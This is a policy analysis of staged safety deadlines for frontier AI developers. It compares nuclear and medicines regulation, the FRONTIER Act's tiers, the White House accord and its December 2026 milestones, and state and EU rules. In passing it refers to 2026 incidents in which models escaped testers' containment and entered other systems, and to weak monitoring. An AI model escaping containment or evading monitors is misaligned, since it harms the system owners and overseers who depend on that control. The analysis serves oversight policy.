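Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and credits INPO with much of the improvement in nuclear safety. But INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, so he had to obtain internal documents through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility subject to freedom of information law. His book also covers only INPO's first 15 years or so.

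INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the NRC, which was issuing new requirements and far more fines in the same period. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* instead traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements against new plants, whose members learned enough engineering and law to find each plant's faults. Neither set of inspectors caught everything. POGO, a watchdog group, claimed in 1996 that the NRC had yet to verify 389 important safety improvements that operators said they had made. INPO's regular visits did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

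The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that a body like INPO can supplement a regulator but cannot replace one. It contrasted INPO with the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while also lobbying for the oil industry. Industry officials told the commission that those standards had fallen to a level almost every operator could easily meet. The government often adopted the institute's standards as regulations, so the official rules were weak too.

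Frontier AI has few leading developers, and a small membership helped INPO succeed. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* gives the small number of nuclear owners, 26 utilities, as one reason the oil industry would find INPO hard to copy. There are even fewer leading AI developers. However, most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost nothing by helping another utility, while AI developers compete for the same customers and may gain from a rival's accident. AI developers also have no common insurer that could raise a careless member's premiums.

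Pressure from competitors has not worked well in AI so far. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, claims that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain. INPO removes the plant's name before sharing lessons with the whole industry, but with only six developers, readers could often guess which one had failed.

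### The search for nitrosamines in medicines

European medicines regulators faced a problem that might affect more companies than they could inspect. In June 2018 a manufacturer reported that valsartan, a common heart medicine, contained a nitrosamine, one of a group of chemicals that probably cause cancer. By then, affected products had probably been on sale for about four years, according to an American estimate cited in AgencyIQ's *With all nitrosamines deadlines passed, EMA updates its guidelines*.

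The European Medicines Agency (EMA) first investigated valsartan and four related medicines. In September 2019 it launched an extent-of-condition review of the whole industry, covering every medicine with a chemically made active ingredient. According to EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025), companies had to assess the risk for all their products, test those at risk, and change any product in which they found a problem. EMA had planned its own scientific evaluation in two phases, and the companies' search began during the first, before regulators had complete evidence.

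| Step for chemically made medicines | Original deadline | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | March 2020 | 31 March 2021 |
| Test products at risk | 26 September 2022 | 26 September 2022 |
| Apply to change the product | 26 September 2022 | 1 October 2023 |

When the scientific evaluation ended in June 2020, EMA added biological medicines, such as vaccines, and gave their makers until 1 July 2023 to finish. The last extension for chemical medicines came on 29 July 2022, two months before the deadline, according to ECA Academy's *Nitrosamine Impurities*. Companies had struggled to develop tests sensitive enough to detect the contamination. They were also finding nitrosamines that form from a medicine's active ingredient and cannot simply be purified away. About 40% of products on the market may be at risk of forming these nitrosamines.

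The regulators kept the testing deadline. HMA's *Information on nitrosamines for marketing authorisation holders*, from the network of national medicines agencies, told companies to submit complete test results by September 2022, even though they had another year to make changes. Citeline's *Europe Stands Firm On Nitrosamine Assessment Deadline For APIs* reports that a separate European body, which certifies active ingredients, refused to extend its own risk assessment deadline for all companies but let them propose a new date in justified cases. Regulators learned the size of the problem before the repairs were finished because they relaxed only the repair deadlines.

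To check so many companies, regulators used standard forms and numerical limits. The limit for each nitrosamine allows a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in 100,000. If a nitrosamine had no limit yet, experts had to set one first. If a product contained no more than 10% of the limit, the company normally had nothing more to do. If it contained more than 10% but stayed within the limit, the company had to amend its authorisation. If it exceeded the limit, the regulator responsible for the product also considered a recall. The forms and limits let regulators concentrate on confirmed problems instead of examining every product in equal depth.

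Some products over the limit could stay on sale for up to three years under a higher temporary limit while their makers corrected them. The higher limit was meant to avoid shortages, though it carried some risk. EMA also required a risk assessment in every application for a new medicine, so newcomers had to meet the requirement from the start.

EMA reports a high rate of compliance with the first step, which shows that companies sent in their assessments but not that the assessments were correct. All the deadlines have passed, but HMA still tells companies to urgently report any nitrosamine they have found and not yet reported. *Information and Guidance for Applicants on the Call for Review*, an undated page from Ireland's regulator, HPRA, describes the programme as still being finalised.

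An AI regulator could send every developer a standard form, but the answers would be harder to sort because nobody has a measure of containment comparable to nanograms of a chemical. The regulator could start with facts that any engineer can check, and first visit developers that ran tests with an outside connection, reduced safeguards and no live monitoring.

### Three tiers of AI developer

The regulator has to know which companies count as developers before it can send each one a form. It could define them by computing power, revenue or spending. Caputo (2025) explains that computing power has been a convenient measure because regulators can track the resources that large training runs need and roughly predict how capable the resulting models will be. Using it also concentrates the burden on the big companies that can best bear it. But Caputo warns that the measure may stop working as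 developers find other ways to improve their models.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines all three measures. A company enters the lowest tier when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. To reach a higher tier, it must also meet both a revenue test and a spending test. Both tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. The last column is a rough estimate because developers seldom publish how much computing they use.

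| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Who probably falls in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Start-ups with little or no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, if they have passed the computing line |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Few firms, perhaps including France's Mistral |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, the owner of xAI; possibly Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia |

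On this estimate, the top tier has five to eight developers and all three tiers together have perhaps a dozen. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have the revenue and probably the spending for the top tier, so their tier depends on whether they have trained a large enough model of their own. One training run could take such a company from no duties to the heaviest ones. A start-up with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier even if it had spent $10 billion, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. It would have to report incidents but would not need an outside auditor.

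The Under Secretary of Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That makes sense if cheaper chips push many harmless models over the thresholds, but it would be a problem if better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. After two years, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with a quarter of the computing, and would have no duties under the bill.

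### Regulating the firm instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that whether a law applies should depend on the company's characteristics rather than on how it trained a particular model. Their sample wording covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower spending threshold for large developers of $1 billion over three years, an average of about $333 million a year.

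They argue first that computing power is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though its training had almost certainly used too little computing to reach the usual threshold. Computing is also hard to count. A law would have to specify, for example, whether the total includes failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. Developers could exploit these rules to keep a model just under the threshold.

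Some dangers also do not come from any single model. A company may fail to protect a valuable training method from theft, or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where one bad process can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products change little once they leave the factory. A law that applies to firms rather than models could require regular disclosures without defining when an updated model counts as a new one.

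The incidents of 2026 support this part of their case because the weaknesses lay partly in test environments and monitoring, which a company uses for many models. A duty on the company would cover all its test environments, including those running models never meant for release.

One objection is that a company could split itself up to stay below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that a split would be obvious in such a small industry. They are more worried by the objection that if dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier, a law for the largest developers will miss those firms. They admit they have no very good answer, though they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

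The FRONTIER Act is a compromise between the two approaches. It uses computing power to determine whether a company is covered and the company's finances to determine how heavy its duties are, so regulators still have to measure computing power. A test based only on spending would avoid that problem but would miss a firm that built a dangerous model cheaply. A law could cover developers that met either test, but there would then be more firms to supervise.

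### Firms outside the line

Any threshold leaves out smaller firms, including some that run dangerous tests. A small firm can run such tests without training a powerful model, because it can download one. Open-weight developers publish the files needed to run their models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the frontier. If that gap holds for hacking, anyone could download a model as skilled as OpenAI's July agents by about November. A repair due 12 months after the break-in would come eight months after that. The gap for hacking may be longer, but even ten months would be shorter than the deadline.

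Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and some may fall below the computing threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion of its parameters, or adjustable numbers, for each piece of text and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. Engineers usually count six operations per parameter per piece, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer Chinese models may have passed the threshold. The bill would cover a foreign developer that does business in the United States, but an American agency would struggle to inspect a company in China or collect a fine from it. The agency could more easily regulate the American cloud companies that offer the model to customers, much as the US car safety regulator dealt with Takata's inflators partly through the car makers.

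The requirements would also not cover shared suppliers such as Irregular, because they train no frontier models. The regulator could make each developer responsible for its testers and allow it to use only firms that had passed a containment check. Medicines regulators could also act on suppliers more directly. Many suppliers of active ingredients hold a European certificate that drug makers rely on, and during the nitrosamine investigation the certifying body suspended many of the certificates for valsartan and two related ingredients. A similar certificate for AI testers would let a regulator warn all of a tester's customers at once by suspending it.

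### When competition law hinders a joint repair

Developers could fix some shared weaknesses together without waiting for a regulator, but competition law limits what rivals may agree to. The oil industry faced this problem when the Deepwater Horizon commission suggested that it copy INPO. Oil & Gas Journal observed that joint action raises more competition-law concerns for oil executives than for regulated utilities. The oil industry might need an exemption, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*.

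The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Developers can usually warn one another about a flaw in a common tool, or publish a containment test that anyone may use, without restricting competition. An agreement to delay new models, boycott a tester or introduce a safeguard on the same day is much riskier. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay introducing those controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

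Good intentions are not a sufficient defence under American competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. A joint pause in training, or the limits on capability that Pachocki proposed, would therefore carry more legal risk than a shared list of flaws. A law that set the limit and the date would remove most of that risk, because each developer would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Competition law also generally allows developers to lobby for such a law together.

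## The deadlines set for AI developers so far

Six companies made safety promises at the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed with the administration on deadlines for some of them.

The administration had already chosen voluntary review in June. An early version of that month's executive order would have given the government up to 90 days to examine a powerful model before its release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Technology companies wanted 14 days, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The final order gave the government up to 30 days.

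### An accord without dates

On 29 September President Trump and technology executives discussed AI safety and new data centres over lunch at the White House. Six of the executives then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

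Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
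- An internal team makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. But the law also determines which accounting standards apply, who may act as an auditor and what happens to a company that publishes false accounts. The accord had no equivalent rules and set no deadlines.

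The signatories left legislation for later, when "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the promises "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. When he announced the task force on 4 October, he published nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

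### A duty to report, with no stated penalty

Five days later, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications and the false police tip. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the officials' full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the officials wrote. They expected every AI company to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and introduce safeguards against a repeat. Curi and colleagues point out that the officials did not explain how they would enforce this or what the penalty would be.

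The officials were asking for more than the companies had promised. Under the accord, companies fix problems and report them to their own boards, but none of the four layers involves telling the government. The officials also cited no law that would require companies to do so.

A deadline of "immediately" is also hard to enforce, because it doesn't specify the day on which a developer becomes late. Anthropic took nine days to tell the police about the false tip, which would have been acceptable under a 15-day deadline like California's but was presumably too slow for the task force.

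The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter includes a study of whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The officials had called such notification compulsory less than a week before adopting the charter. They did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, Stan reports.

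They did begin to build a reporting system. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to create ways for developers to warn the government of breaches and other problems, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the accord. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Both can enforce existing law, for example against a company that deceives its customers, but no law requires these reports, so enforcing existing law does not help when one is late.

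The White House set up the task force for 120 days, ending on 12 February 2027. By then the task force has to report to Trump on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible effects of too much regulation. A study commissioned from the president's science advisers will cover "model control and accountability". The task force's term will end 12 days after the last date agreed with the companies unless the White House extends it.

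### The December milestones

Task force officials met representatives of the six companies on 3 December and settled the dates. The White House described the dates in a statement, using a variety of verbs. The table follows the quotations in CNA and, for the announcement about internal controls, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

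| Date | Milestone | How firm the wording is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | "Agreed", in CNA's paraphrase | The team's size and its power to stop a test |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed", in CNA's paraphrase | Who qualifies, and when the first audit is due |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls against unexpected access to systems | "Agreed to announce" | When the controls have to work |
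| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" | Whether all six adopt the same standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" | Whether anyone outside the company sees the result |

Some press accounts made the dates sound firmer. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a summary of a report by the news site Semafor, describes the board committee as a promise, but the White House wrote only that the companies would aim for a meeting. According to the summary, an official told Semafor that the companies would also set a clear timetable for their internal controls. That timetable could matter more than any of the five milestones because it might show when the controls will work.

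The companies and the White House have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies also promised roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of the year. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

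Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as writing that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That is fair in one respect, because nobody could have said before December that a signatory was late. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each company for its auditor's name.

### What the milestones would change

A staged requirement should address the shared cause of the failures, cover every relevant developer and separate quick measures from lasting ones. It should also specify who checks compliance and what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

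The promised controls address the right problem, since what went wrong in 2026 was that models entered other people's systems. But by the end of December a company only has to announce a process, which it could do without changing any of its tests. The milestones do not mention verified isolation, live alarms or outside testers such as Irregular. The accord also calls for monitoring "during training and deployment", which may not cover evaluations, the stage at which the models at Irregular got out. The promise to keep models out of other systems isn't limited to those stages, so a company that took the accord seriously would apply the controls to its evaluations too.

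The accord has few signatories, but they include all four developers whose models escaped from Irregular's tests. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed, nor have the start-ups, the Chinese developers or the testing firms. The accord refers to every company "training and deploying frontier models", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that far more companies deploy such models than train them. The law firm says it is unclear whether the companies that deploy them will adopt the accord.

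Both deadlines are for preparatory steps, hiring an auditor and writing a standard, rather than for a quick safeguard followed by a lasting repair. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants had to have a working backup system by one deadline and a better one by a later deadline. An equivalent for AI would be a ban, starting on 31 December, on tests with reduced safeguards in any environment that nobody had checked for outside connections, followed by a tested containment standard later in 2027.

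At the invented rate of 0.5 incidents per developer a year, six developers would have about one incident during the delay between the signing of the accord and 31 January. None of the milestones requires a company to lower that rate in the meantime, although several companies had already tightened their own controls.

The external auditor and the board committee do the checking, and the company chooses both. Faisal notes that the December date is for hiring the auditor and that no date is set for finishing an audit. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly because careless firms can otherwise undercut careful ones. The writer would benefit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable because a company that decides what its auditor examines can meet the milestone with a very light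 review.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty except embarrassment, which deters companies only if outsiders can see the failure. Outsiders can probably find out whether a company has named an auditor, but they are less likely to learn whether its minimum standards are adequate or whether its board committee found a problem in January.

### The case for voluntary dates

Trump's case against mandatory rules is mostly about competition with China. When he signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said there would be only one winner and that companies could not seek approval from 50 states, according to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, counted more than 1,000 state bills and called for a single federal standard. Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), instead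 expects good rules to develop through dialogue. He says risk models developed this way when the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked on them with the financial industry.

The voluntary route is also quick. The first milestones fall 93 days after the signing, about half the time the FRONTIER Act would give officials just to write the first rules. Congress had not passed that bill, so a president who wanted common dates by the end of 2026 had few other ways to get them. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". Developers may well put more effort into controls they helped to design.

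Critics reply that promises are not enough when a company's interests change. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the June order but said the government must be able to block the release of dangerous systems. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, questioned whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity.

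The critics have some historical support. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, as Crowell & Moring note, but the break-ins of 2026 still happened. This shows that a company's general promise is weak evidence about whether its test machines have an open connection, though it doesn't prove that a law would have prevented the break-ins.

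The comparison with finance is weaker than Clayton suggests. Banks discuss their risk models with the Federal Reserve knowing that it can inspect them, restrict their business and fine them. Developers have no comparable reason to give way when they disagree with the task force. The accord also does not provide the single standard that Sacks wanted, since each company has promised its own internal standards.

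The argument about China depends on how much a measure slows a developer. A long halt in training might delay it by months, but hiring an auditor should not. The signatories declared the controls "critical" whether or not the law required them. If they meant it, a law with the same content would add little beyond paperwork and the risk of lawsuits. The risk of writing a bad technical choice into law is a better reason to wait, but it hardly applies to a duty to report incidents, which depends much less on the technology.

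The companies have also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise competition concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### California's plan for auditors

California is working out who should be allowed to check a developer's safety, a question the accord leaves open. An executive order of 18 September 2026 called for recommendations by 16 November, criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and a registry of auditors by 1 December 2027. It is unclear whether officials delivered the recommendations on time. Crowell & Moring reports that the state has also enacted laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, and that Illinois requires safety audits.

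These dates bind state officials rather than developers, so they do not by themselves make anyone's tests safer. But the order makes sense, because California would decide what makes a verifier competent before publishing a list of those who qualify. The accord's signatories, however, are to hire their auditors four months before California's criteria are due and 11 months before the registry. An auditor hired in December might not qualify. Or officials might write the criteria to fit the firms that the largest developers have already chosen, because they would be reluctant to exclude them.

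Hiring auditors early is still sensible for simple checks, such as whether a test machine has an outside connection. On harder questions, such as whether a monitor would catch a reckless model, a poor auditor could wrongly reassure the companies. They could limit this risk by signing one-year contracts, which would end in December 2027, about when the registry is due. After that, they could choose only auditors on the registry.

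California's next governor, who takes office in January 2027, could revoke any date set only by the order. A date set by statute would stay in force unless the legislature changed it or a federal challenge succeeded. The December 2025 federal order also directed the Commerce Department to attach conditions to some broadband funding, so states with AI laws the administration opposes might lose money.

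### The calendar from December 2026

New York's RAISE Act takes effect between the accord's two dates. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is binding and specific, unlike the task force's "immediately", but it covers a narrower set of incidents.

In the European Union, the main duties for makers of general-purpose models already apply, including safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models. The next deadline for these developers is 2 August 2027, when models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 must also comply. Developers will have replaced many of those models by then, so the deadline probably matters less for frontier models than for older models that businesses still use.

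The American bills have no calendar dates because their deadlines run from enactment. If the FRONTIER Act became law in its July form on 1 March 2027, the first rules would be due on 28 August. In the table, "officials only" means the deadline creates no duty for developers.

| Date | What is due | Who has to do it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Internal team, external auditor and announced process for internal controls | Six signatories of the accord | Voluntary |
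| 1 January 2027 | Compliance with New York's RAISE Act, including incident reports within 72 hours | Large frontier developers | Binding |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards and a meeting of the board committee | Six signatories of the accord | Voluntary |
| 12 February 2027 | Report to the president on AI risks and standards | Super Intelligence Force | Binding, officials only |
| 1 May 2027 | Criteria for verifiers in California | State officials | Binding, officials only |
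| 2 August 2027 | Compliance with the EU's AI Act for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models | Binding |
| 1 December 2027 | Registry of auditors in California | State officials | Binding, officials only |
| 7 days after discovery of an incident, once in force | Report under the AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers the bill covers | Proposed |
| 90 days after enactment | Rules under the AI Kill Switch Act on the ability to shut systems down | Department of Homeland Security | Proposed |
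| 180 days after enactment | Rules under the FRONTIER Act on safety frameworks and verification organisations | Under Secretary of Commerce | Proposed |
| 1 year after enactment | Published safety frameworks under the FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers | Proposed |
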